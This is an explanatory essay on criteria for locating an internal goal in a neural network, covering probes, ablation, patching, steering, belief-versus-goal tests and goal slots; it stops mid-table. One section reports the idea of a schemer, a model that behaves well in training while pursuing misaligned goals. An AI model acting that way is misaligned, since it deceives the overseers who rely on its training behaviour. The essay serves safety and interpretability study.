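# Criteria for Finding a Goal Inside a Neural Network

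## What it means to say that a network has an objective

In the sense that matters to AI safety research, a neural network has a goal if it uses an internal criterion to select actions that lead to a target outcome. That criterion is its internal objective, and researchers disagree about what would count as finding one. Part of the difficulty is that engineers write the training procedure but not the computation that the trained network carries out, so they cannot look up its purpose in the code as they could with an ordinary program.

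A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. The input numbers might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, or codes that stand for words. Each layer is made up of many small units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and often applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero. The number it produces is called its activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input. When the last layer picks an action, such as a step up or left in a maze, researchers call the whole mapping from observations to actions a policy.

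Training adjusts a network's weights to improve a score, called the training objective. The score may be a loss to minimize, such as the error in predicting the next word of a text, or a reward to maximize, such as points for reaching a piece of cheese. The training program computes the score outside the network, and the finished network can run without any trace of it. The network's behavior after training may not match this objective. *High-level interpretability* (Colognese and Jose, 2023) examines maze networks, including one that was rewarded for reaching cheese that was always in the top-right corner during training. In later mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network fairly consistently went to the top-right corner instead. Someone who had read only the reward function would have predicted the wrong behavior, and the training mazes could not have exposed the mistake because the cheese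 was always in that corner.

### Behavioral and mechanistic attribution

People usually attribute a goal to a system because the goal lets them predict what the system does. This is behavioral attribution, whereas mechanistic attribution is based on how the system's internal parts are organized. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (Xu, 2021) explains the difference with an analogy from the theory of computation.

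A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves among a fixed set of states as it reads, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if at least one sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same strings, though the equivalent may need far more states. For example, a nondeterministic automaton with 11 states can accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1. A deterministic automaton needs 1,024 states to do this, because its state has to encode the last ten symbols.

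A machine's inputs and outputs cannot settle whether it is deterministic or nondeterministic. Xu distinguishes two senses of the term. A machine is behaviorally nondeterministic to the extent that a nondeterministic description of its input-output mapping is simpler than a deterministic one, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its transitions branch. A deterministic 1,024-state machine that emulates the nondeterministic 11-state one is therefore nondeterministic only in the behavioral sense.

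Xu treats goals the same way. A system is mechanistically goal-directed, roughly, if one can separate it into "a goal that is being pursued" and an optimization process that pursues it. Xu adapted further conditions from a literature review by Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman. The part of the mechanism that makes up the goal should be relatively compact, and the optimization process should be able to achieve the goal in a broad range of environments. Assuming that the system has the goal should also help predict its internal structure, and a system counts as more goal-directed the more efficiently it pursues the goal. Xu dropped one item from the review, far-sightedness, because short-sighted and far-sighted systems may differ mechanically only in the rate at which they discount later rewards, which is a single number.

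Xu illustrated the gap between behavior and mechanism with a maze-solver that might use either a good set of heuristics (rules of thumb) or depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes and backs up at dead ends. Shimi objected in a comment that the two solvers would behave alike only in the mazes used for training and testing, and that if they did behave alike in every possible maze, the internal difference would be irrelevant.

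The first part of Shimi's objection seems right, and it strengthens the practical case for looking inside a network. Tests cover a finite number of inputs, and people usually ask about a network's goal to learn what it will do on the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, similarly notes that two models can give the same outputs while one relies on features that carry over to new situations and the other on brittle shortcuts. The second part of the objection is harder to assess, since it would turn every fact about goals into a fact about behavior in some possible situation.

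Xu's account also leaves open how often real systems divide this neatly. Xu conjectured that an agent that is behaviorally goal-directed will also be mechanistically goal-directed, at least when its goal is complicated and its environment diverse. Xu listed as an open question how much optimization a collection of heuristics could store in advance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) adds that a single system might contain several algorithms that all steer toward the same cheese.

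### The objective as a criterion for selecting actions

Colognese and Jose's definition requires less than Xu's. An agent that reaches some target outcome must have an internal mechanism for selecting actions that lead there, and they define the internal objective as the criterion this mechanism must use to tell those actions from others. The mechanism may search explicitly through possible actions, follow heuristics, or combine the two. The criterion in a chess engine is the evaluation function that directs the search for good moves, and in a thermostat it is the constant that represents the ideal room temperature.

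An objective can be hard to find even in a system as simple as a thermostat, where nobody doubts that it is there. *Notes on Internal Objectives in Toy Models of Agents* (Colognese, 2024) writes out a thermostat as a neural network with two hidden units. If the target is 20 degrees and the current temperature is T, the first unit computes 20 − T and the second computes T − 20, and both replace negative results with zero. The network turns on the radiator if the first number is at least as large as the second, and otherwise turns on the air conditioning. At 17 degrees the units give 3 and 0, so the radiator comes on, and at 23 degrees they give 0 and 3, so the air conditioning comes on.

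The target is stored in the biases, the constants that the units add, so training would set it and no activation has to carry it. The number 20 does not have to appear anywhere in the network. Doubling the weights and biases leading into the hidden units and halving the weights leading out changes the size of the biases to 40 but leaves the thermostat's behavior exactly the same. Colognese suggests that the target information is better understood as lying in the whole mapping from the measured temperature to the outputs.

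Colognese and Jose define what to look for inside a trained network, but not how to recognize it. They admit that "criterion" and "action-selection mechanism" are fuzzy concepts, and they had no method for locating the mechanism.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Much of the interest in the question comes from arguments about how dangerous advanced AI might be. On the podcast AXRP (2025), researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso traced the worry about losing control of AI to the idea that an AI wants something that more resources would help it achieve. Garriga-Alonso suggested that without such a long-term want, there may be much less to worry about. Behavior alone may not reveal the want because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a system with misaligned goals could behave well whenever doing so helped it reach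 them. Researchers call such a system a schemer. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses a counting argument that training is more likely to produce a schemer than a non-schemer, because a very wide range of long-term goals would lead a schemer to perform well in training, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do so.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this reasoning. They point out that a parallel argument would falsely predict that networks almost always memorize their training data and fail on anything new. They also reject what they call goal realism, which they think lies behind the reasoning. This is the view that a system's goals are real internal states that explain its behavior. (Some writers go further and imagine a "goal slot" whose contents could be exchanged.) Belrose and Pope instead defend goal reductionism,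 the view that talk of goals only summarizes patterns in behavior. On their account, a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may or may not choose to describe the result as the pursuit of a goal.

They extend the argument even to systems that do contain an explicit objective. Suppose a hospital's planning system asks a language model for N possible operation plans, scores each with a classifier that estimates the odds of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The system's behavior depends on which plans the language model tends to propose as well as on the scoring. They argue that a very large N would turn up plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than cunning schemes to prevent lawsuits.

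The example is a good reason not to infer "the system will pursue a low score by any means" from "this part scores the options". It gives weaker support to reductionism as a general thesis. The classifier is a real part of the system and explains why one plan was chosen over the others, so an internal criterion can be causally real and still be a poor guide to what the system would do under extreme pressure. The dispute is partly about how much a state must explain to count as a "goal", and experiments on networks can inform that question but not settle it.

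### Probes, ablation, patching and steering

Those experiments rely on a handful of tools, and a network small enough to check by hand is enough to explain them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed one that takes in a single number x, computes three activations, and produces an output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output y always equals the input x. We can interpret x as the column of a maze where the cheese is, and y as the column where the network sends a mouse.

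A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. Here, they would run the network on many mazes, record h₁ each time, and train the probe to predict the cheese's column from h₁. Ablation switches a part off by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, to see how the output changes. Patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. For instance, a researcher can run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save one component's activations, and insert them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. Steering adds a chosen amount to an activation or sets it by hand to push behavior in some direction.

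The table shows the result of applying each tool to each activation when the cheese is in column 3, so the undisturbed output is 3. The patch comes from a run with the cheese in column 7.

| Activation | Can a probe read the cheese's column? | Output after ablation (set to 0) | Output after patching | Output after steering (add 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| h₂ | No | 3 | 3 | 7 |
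| h₃ | Yes | 0 | 7 | 5 |

A probe can read the cheese's position perfectly from h₁, but h₁ has no effect on the network's output because its outgoing weight is zero. Adding 2 to h₂ sends the mouse to column 7, as if the cheese had moved, although h₂ carries no information about the cheese. Only h₃ both carries the cheese's position and passes it on.

Trained networks show the same mismatch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports it in vision networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models encode linguistic properties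 that their learned task does not require.

Information that a network doesn't use can be left over from earlier processing. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property of interest or, if it is complex enough, by computing the property itself. One safeguard that Barez and colleagues describe is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A small difference suggests that the probe's own capacity explains its success. Colognese and Jose had treated probe scores as a measure of how much information about the cheese the activations contain, until a reader pointed out that the raw image always contains at least as much. A probe measures how easily a simple model can extract the information, and they amended their text to say so.

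To find out whether a network uses what a probe has found, one has to intervene. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers take the direction w that a probe relies on and remove it from the activations h:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers remove it and check whether the network gets worse at its task. If it does, and the removal damaged nothing else, the network was using the information. If it does not, the test is inconclusive, because the network may have a second copy of the information or a backup route.

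Patching has a trap of its own, which was Makelov and colleagues' reason for building the toy network. Researchers often patch a direction that combines several activations. Suppose one patches along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, again from column 7 into column 3. The activations become (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2·2 + 3 = 7, exactly as if one had patched h₃. The unused variation in h₁ has spilled over into h₂, which can move the output but normally never does. (In so small a network the verdict depends on the choice of axes, as they acknowledge.)

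A similar effect occurs in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences where it has to work out which of two people receives an object. Patching a single direction in one block of units reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent on average, but patching the entire block slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that could not reach the output should have made no difference if the direction were a genuine representation, yet the effect fell to 13.5 percent. A successful patch is much better evidence than a successful probe, but it still needs checking against what is known about the surrounding mechanism.

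### The four criteria

Several proposals in the literature suggest conditions that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a goal. Four of them recur:

1. A compact internal state stands for the target, and changing that state redirects many kinds of behavior.
2. The state keeps the same role when the surroundings, the wording or the task changes.
3. Behavior depends on what the state is about, so that a network whose goal is cheese acts differently from one whose goal is yellow things once the cheese is no longer yellow.
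4. The network uses the state to select among actions.

These criteria do not come from a single agreed list. The first draws on Xu's demand for compactness and on John Wentworth's 2022 idea of "retargeting the search", which means redirecting an AI's internal search process to a new target. Wentworth's idea inspired the experiments in *Searching for Goals*. The second has a precedent in Xu's condition that pursuit of the objective should succeed in a broad range of environments.

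The third resembles an older method in animal psychology called reward devaluation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes how experimenters stop a familiar outcome from being rewarding, for example by moving the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat soon stops running to the old place, the experimenters take this as evidence of a goal representation, but if it keeps going there, they attribute its behavior to habit.

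The fourth turns Colognese and Jose's definition into a test. They call the properties they derived from the definition "rather weak", because a maze-solver also uses information about the walls to select its actions, even though it isn't trying to reach them.

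## What distinguishes a goal from a belief or a mere representation

If a researcher edits a state inside a maze-solving network and the path changes, the state might represent the network's goal, such as cheese, or only an obstacle, such as a wall. Philosophers make much the same distinction between desires and beliefs in people, and attempts to make it in networks mostly start from their work.

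### Fodor's conditions

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are representations inside the head. To count as one, a state must have content that can be evaluated against the world, causal powers, and effects that roughly fit the generalizations of common-sense psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used a version of these conditions for desires in AI agents, which Friedman and Duede (2026) describe in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a model can settle such questions without a close study of its behavior.

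Evaluable content is the easiest of the three conditions to explain. A belief such as "the cheese is in the corner" is true or false, and a goal such as "get to the cheese" is either satisfied or not. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) illustrates causal powers with Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could still classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. To check that the model used this information, the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match.

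Othello-GPT's board representation therefore has evaluable content and causal powers, but it is not a goal, since the model isn't trying to bring about the position that is already on the board. These two conditions rule out information the system doesn't use, but they don't separate goals from beliefs. Common-sense psychology makes that distinction. According to the generalization that Friedman and Duede cite, a system that desires something is disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true. A person who wants a beer and wrongly believes there is one in the fridge will walk to the fridge. The belief alone would not make them go, and they could act on the same belief if they wanted to throw the beer away.

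This condition requires stable dispositions to act, which are harder to show in a language model than representations are. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. They call the models' behavior in games suggestive but not decisive.

Cappelen and Dever ask for more than Fodor did. According to Friedman and Duede, they list eight features and count a system as having a desire if it has enough of them. These features include taking pleasure in the thought of having got what it wants, believing that the thing is good, and having its attention drawn to information about whether it will get it. It is unclear what would count as pleasure in a network. Attention is more promising because researchers can measure which information a network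 processes most heavily, though a maze-solving network may well process walls heavily too, even if they are not its goal.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from goals by their direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, while a goal should bring the world to fit it. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*, Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, gives the example of beer in a fridge. If I believe there is beer in the fridge but open it and find none, I should drop the belief. If I intend to put beer in the fridge and find none, I should buy some. Both states are about beer being in the fridge, so their content cannot distinguish them.

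"Should" is not something a researcher can measure in activations, but it suggests two things to look for: what changes the state, and what the state changes. Suppose a small network can send a mouse either to cheese or to water. It computes the cheese's column c, the water's column w, and a number g that is 1 when the mouse is after cheese and 0 when it is after water. The column it sends the mouse to is

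y = g·c + (1 − g)·w

With cheese in column 7, water in column 2 and g = 1, the mouse goes to column 7. If someone moves the cheese to column 5, c changes to 5 and g stays at 1. If a researcher instead leaves the cheese in column 7 and sets c to 4, the mouse goes to column 4 and finds nothing. If the researcher sets g to 0, the mouse goes to column 2 and finds water. So c tracks the cheese's location, and giving it a false value makes the mouse fail, while changing g makes the mouse succeed at getting something else.

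The toy network in the previous section had no such g. Its only working activation, h₃, carried the cheese's column straight to the output, and one could read it equally well as "the cheese is in column 3" or "go to column 3". Nothing inside the network distinguished these readings, because the network could use the information in only one way. A belief and a goal become separable when the same information can serve more than one target. Even then, the labels are open to dispute, since a skeptic could describe g as a belief about which of the two targets is worth having.

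### Standards for beliefs, applied to goals

Researchers have worked harder on finding beliefs in networks than on finding goals, and they have some explicit standards to show for it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what researchers read from the representation is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
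- Coherence: the readings are close to logically consistent, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: one method of reading works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use: the model uses the representation in the way one would expect of a belief when it works out what to write.

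No single standard is enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone and got impressive scores, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model that assigns a high probability to one should assign a low probability to the other. But many properties besides truth are coherent in this way, including "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to check".

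Accuracy does not carry over to goals, because a goal is neither true nor false. A mouse that is after cheese is not mistaken just because the cheese is far away. This loss is more serious than losing one test out of four, because researchers also need known answers to train probes. For beliefs, they can use statements everyone agrees are true, such as "Paris is in France", but they have no equivalent for goals. Using the training objective as the obvious substitute can give the probe wrong labels. The network that went to the top-right corner instead of the cheese was rewarded for cheese, so a researcher might wrongly label its goal "cheese".

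The coherence requirement for beliefs applies only partly to goals. A goal should stay the same when reworded, but it need not be consistent with the system's other goals. Someone who is sure that Paris is in France has to reject the claim that it isn't, but a person can reasonably want both to eat chocolate cake and to lose weight. It is fair to require consistency only once that person has decided what to do.

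Uniformity applies to goals for the same reason Herrmann and Levinstein give for beliefs. It lets researchers read the state in situations where they do not already know the answer. They acknowledge that the standard is pragmatic. If a network stored the same kind of information differently for each subject, its representation could still count as uniform if people had a theory of where to look. A goal that moves between layers as the task changes could count as uniform under the same condition.

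The criterion of use also applies to goals, but it requires a different test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain to stay dry. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity, and it recommends the newspaper, which offers some temporary protection. The advice is worse, but it still aims at keeping the person dry. If its goal changed instead, the model would keep its belief about umbrellas but use it for another purpose. For example, a model that aimed to get the person soaked would recommend leaving the umbrella at home.

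One answer rarely separates the two. A model might recommend leaving the umbrella behind because it represents umbrellas as useless or because it aims at a soaking. Offering it a raincoat would help, since a model with a false belief about umbrellas should take the raincoat, and a model aiming at a soaking should refuse that as well. Herrmann and Levinstein make a related point about deception. True beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so nobody can predict from a system's beliefs what it will do without knowing what it is after. (Experimenters have separated goals from beliefs inside a network, by a method that belongs with the fourth criterion, use in selecting actions.)

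Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four standards on language models. They trained simple probes, with controls, on the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads from and adds to) and on the outputs of single attention heads (the components that move information from earlier words to later ones). Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the directions the probes found reliably changed the models' later behavior, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. Coherence was moderate. The models did reasonably well on uniformity, since probes trained on diverse data yielded directions for truth that stayed consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

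This is good evidence that these models have something like beliefs, and it shows that researchers can turn philosophical standards into measurements. The result for use calls for some care, because a direction can pass both a probe test and a steering test without the network relying on it, as the diagonal in the earlier toy network would. The uniformity result also depends on how varied the training data is. Marks and Tegmark had earlier found that the direction for truth could differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

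### Williams's marks of an intention

Beliefs and intentions are at opposite ends of the process that leads to action. In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Iwan Williams looked for intentions in language models by comparing two kinds of state that researchers had already found with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, several of them from Michael Bratman's work on planning. The abstract, on Williams's PhilPeople page, describes the result as mixed.

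One kind is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). Give a language model the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", followed by "up", and it will probably answer "down". The researchers identified a small set A of attention heads that mattered most for such a task, averaged each head's output over many example prompts, and added up the averages:

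v = Σ ā, summed over the heads a in A

where ā is the average output of head a. When they inserted the vector for antonyms while the model was processing "common" with no examples at all, it answered "rare". Other tasks, such as translating English into Spanish or naming a country's capital, have vectors of their own.

The other kind is the output feature, which comes from Anthropic's work on its model Claude. The researchers replaced parts of the model with components that copy those parts' behavior but have far fewer active units, which makes each unit easier to interpret. An output feature is a unit that promotes a particular word in the answer. In the best-known case, Claude continued a poem that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote any of the second line. It made "rabbit"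 more likely as the last word and influenced the words leading up to it.

| Mark of an intention | What it requires | Function vectors | Output features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state's job is to make the world match its content | Some evidence, with complications | Some evidence, with complications |
| Temporal distance | It can concern outcomes well in the future | Fairly strong; at least ten tokens ahead | Fairly strong; at least ten tokens ahead |
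| Abstraction | Many different outcomes can satisfy it | Fairly strong | Fairly strong |
| Commitment | It settles what to do and resists reconsideration | Weak | Weak |
| Planning | It calls up means and rules out conflicting intentions | Little studied | Fairly strong |

Whether a state is a belief or a goal depends partly on what "directive function" means. In one sense, a state's function is simply what it does, and on that reading both candidates direct the model's output. In a stricter sense, a function is whatever explains why the thing exists, as hearts exist because pumping blood helped ancestral animals survive. Language models first learn by predicting the next word of text that somebody else wrote, without writing anything themselves. A feature for "rabbit" that arose this way arose as a prediction, but it directs the output when the model later writes a poem of its own. Williams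 suggests that whether such a feature is a belief or a goal may vary between models, depending on whether their training also involved generating text. It may even vary within one run, because while a model is still reading a prompt, its features are not producing any words and may only represent what the prompt contains.

Both candidates fall furthest short on commitment. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) summarizes Bratman's view that desires are considerations an agent weighs against one another, while intentions settle the matter and constrain what the agent plans next. People may well want to spend the same week in Denmark and Thailand, but they do not normally intend to. When the "rabbit" feature was active, so were features for "habit" and "grab it", and all of them influenced what came next. The model then drew its words at random according to their probabilities, so the poem might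 have ended differently on another run.

By that standard, the "rabbit" feature is more like a desire than an intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind, and that it shapes how they carry out their main plan. But a goal in the sense of an internal objective does not need commitment. A chess engine considers many moves until the last moment, and it still has a criterion for choosing among them. In the poem, the criterion would be whatever made "rabbit" and "habit" candidates but excluded "dog", and Williams points to a circuit in which a feature for rhyming with "it" activates features for suitable words. A joint paper by Williams and several colleagues, also listed on PhilPeople, is more favorable to intentions than the first, arguing that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may arise in at least some AI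 models.

I would put function vectors further from goals than the table suggests. The antonym vector makes the model run one routine on whatever word it is given, which leaves no choice of means for a target to guide. A command to a muscle also has a directive function, but it is not a goal. Function vectors also do poorly on uniformity. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept point in nearly unrelated directions when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

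### The chess program that brings its queen out early

People can describe some systems as having a goal that no part of the system represents. Daniel Dennett gives an example in a review of Fodor reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program amounted to an instruction to bring the queen out. The designer phrased the remark as a belief, but could as easily have said that the program wants its queen out, since its play fits both descriptions.

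Dennett did not describe how the program worked, but one version might count the squares its pieces can move to and pick the move that gives the highest count. After both sides have advanced the king's pawn by two squares, White's queen can move to 4 squares from its starting position, but could move to 15 from f3. Few other moves gain as much, so the program brings the queen out, although its scoring rule contains nothing about queens or openings.

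This version's internal objective is mobility, and early queen moves are a by-product. One can test this with a position where the queen would gain no mobility by coming out. The program would leave the queen where it is, while a program whose goal was to develop its queen early would still bring it out. The designer's description is a good behavioral attribution for ordinary openings, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it elsewhere.

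Fodor responded in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a mental state's content can have causal effects only where the system explicitly represents it. This correctly rules out "queen out early" as a goal, but it is too strict for goals in general. The thermostat of the previous section has a target of 20 degrees even if the number 20 appears nowhere in it, and a programmer could build the preference for mobility into the order of operations without writing it down as data. "Queen out early" fails as a goal because the program doesn't select moves by that criterion, rather than because it isn't written down.

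### The character's goal and the model's goal

Language models present the opposite problem, because a model can represent a goal that it may not have. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model predicting the next word can infer what sort of agent probably wrote the text so far, including its beliefs and goals, and that these representations shape what the model writes next. For example, a model continuing a crime novel would predict the text better if it represented that the thief wants a diamond.

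That state would pass most of the tests so far. It has evaluable content, and it has causal powers, since changing "diamond" to "painting" would change the story. The thief would even act as common-sense psychology predicts. But the state fails on direction of fit. In a novel where the thief gets caught, the model uses the thief's goal to write convincing attempts that fail. It treats the goal as a fact about the character, much as a maze-solver treats a wall. To detect this, one would have to check whether the model steers the plot so that the thief gets the painting, including in stories where everything else points to failure. Checking only that the thief now reaches for the painting would not be enough.

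Models can also represent a user's goal without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that, in six models from four families, probes could read what a user was trying to accomplish with a message, even when the user never stated it. Some of the models still answered the literal wording. Within a model, the intent was readable several layers before it drove the output. When a model failed to act on the intent, steering along a closely related direction could make it do so. A network can therefore contain a usable representation of someone's goal without using it, so finding one is weak evidence about what the network itself pursues.

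Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would go further and deny that a language model has goals of its own in any sense that matters for moral responsibility. On this view, a model's apparent intentions are borrowed from people, and a learned mapping from inputs to probabilities fully describes how it works. The argument about responsibility may be right, but describing a model as a mapping does not rule out an internal objective, since automata with the same inputs and outputs can work differently inside. Herrmann and Levinstein answer a similar argument about belief by noting that training which rewards only prediction does not tell us what a model represents in order to predict well.

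The distinction between a character's goal and the model's is also less clear than the novel makes it seem. A chatbot's helpful assistant is a character too, in the sense that the model produces the words such an assistant would write. If the assistant can send emails and run programs, the actions the model writes for the character are actually carried out. A goal that the model represents as the character's would then guide real actions, including new attempts when the first one failed. For AI safety, it would hardly matter that the model began by describing someone else.

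## A localized representation that controls many behaviors

A robot taking a parcel to a loading bay chooses corridors, avoids obstacles and puts the parcel down based on where the parcel has to go. If one internal state represents the destination, changing that state should change all of these behaviors together. The first criterion is based on this expectation. To test it, researchers have to decide what counts as a compact state, and they use "localized" for several different properties.

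### Three senses of "localized"

In the simplest sense, a representation is localized if it occupies only a few of the network's components, such as 5 attention heads out of several hundred. A researcher could list those heads and leave the others alone.

A representation can also be spread over many components but lie along a single direction. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and moving the target from left to right raises the activations of 500 of them by 0.1 and lowers the rest by 0.1. The change follows one line through the 1,000-dimensional space of activations, so a single number, the position along that line, captures the target's position even though no small group of units does. Several such directions make up a subspace. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, point out that single units often play several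 roles at once, so methods that only replace whole units will miss representations of this kind.

"Localized" can also mean that one part can be replaced without changing the rest. For example, typing a new address into a car's navigation system changes the destination but leaves the map and the route-finding program as they were. A river has no such part, so engineers would have to reshape the land along its course to make it end somewhere else.

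A state can be localized in the sense that it corresponds to one direction in a language model's activations, but not in the sense that it can be changed independently of everything else. Pushing the activations along that direction may change the content of the model's answers but also, if the push is strong enough, make them incoherent.

### The goal slot

A goal slot would be the extreme case of this independence. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes a picture of an AI as a "goal-achieving engine" with a separate slot for its goal, so that changing the slot's contents would immediately direct the engine toward a new goal. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce such a slot because it would be inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who notes that a fully flexible system has to learn and keep information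 that is useless for its present goal but might serve another, and has to give up shortcuts that work for only one goal. For example, a mouse whose cheese is always in the top-right corner needs only a habit of going up and right, but with a goal slot it would have to know the way to every square.

Belrose and Pope add that training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling one from reusable modules. This is weaker evidence, since a network trained as a whole may still develop separate parts, just as animals evolved separate organs even though natural selection acts on the whole animal.

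In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) gives reasons to expect something like a slot after all. A general-purpose search process takes in any problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. It can also solve the smaller problems within a large one. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a route-finder that accepts any start and end point can handle both. A network that reuses one search process needs less machinery than one with a separate routine for every subproblem, and Wentworth expects training on varied problems to favor compact solutions. Flexibility may also be less of a drawback than Millidge suggests, because many useful shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal, as when straight-line distance is a good guide on most road trips regardless of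 destination.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Millidge's applies best to a network that trains on one target and Wentworth's to one that meets many. But Wentworth's argument from subproblems mainly supports a slot for the network's current subproblem. While the planner looks for a route to Sacramento, the slot contains Sacramento. Replacing it with "Portland" would change the first leg, but the planner might still be trying to reach Seattle, because its final destination could be fixed somewhere else. So a researcher who finds a slot and redirects the network through it may have found only the current subgoal.

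A related proposal measures how localized a network's goal is, rather than only asking whether the network has a goal slot. It identifies the goal with the smallest set of parameters that must change for the network to pursue something meaningfully different without losing any capability. This set would be tiny in a network with a goal slot, but would include most of the parameters in a game-playing network that had memorized a move for every position. The smaller the share of parameters in this set, the more the network resembles a general-purpose system that could pursue other goals.

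The definition is attractive but hard to apply. A network with only 1,000 parameters has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of 10, too many to try. Retraining the network on a new reward and seeing which parameters change would not isolate the goal, because the network's habits and knowledge of the environment would change too. It is also unclear how to measure the size of a change. A simple edit along one direction can slightly alter every weight in a layer, so counting the changed weights would make it look enormous.

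### Scoring locality and breadth

Researchers must first choose a candidate, either a set of components or a direction. They patch or steer it and measure the effect on several distinct behaviors, then repeat this with random sets of equal size. There is no standard score for the result, but two simple ones show what the criterion requires.

Suppose the network has N components and the candidate set contains k of them. Its locality is

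L = 1 − log k / log N

A single component scores 1 and the entire network scores 0. For a subspace, k is its number of dimensions and N is the number of dimensions in the layer.

To measure breadth, researchers patch in activations from runs with a different target and record how often each behavior fits the new target. For behavior i, call this rate cᵢ for the candidate set, rᵢ for the average random set, and aᵢ when they patch every component. The candidate's score on that behavior is

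sᵢ = (cᵢ − rᵢ) / (aᵢ − rᵢ)

The score is 0 if the candidate does no better than random sets and 1 if it does as well as the whole network. Breadth, B, is the share of behaviors on which the candidate scores at least 0.5.

Imagine that the parcel robot's network has 1,000 units, and that researchers suspect 10 of them of representing the destination. They patch activations from runs to the west bay into runs to the east bay. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each behavior fits the west bay. (The figures for all 1,000 units can fall short of 100 because robots bound for the west bay sometimes take another route too.)

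| Behavior | 10 random units | 10 candidate units | All 1,000 units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns west at the first junction | 5 | 86 | 95 | 0.9 |
| Takes the western detour around a blockage | 10 | 66 | 90 | 0.7 |
| Recharges at the western station | 20 | 56 | 80 | 0.6 |
| Puts the parcel on the west bay's shelf | 5 | 24 | 100 | 0.2 |

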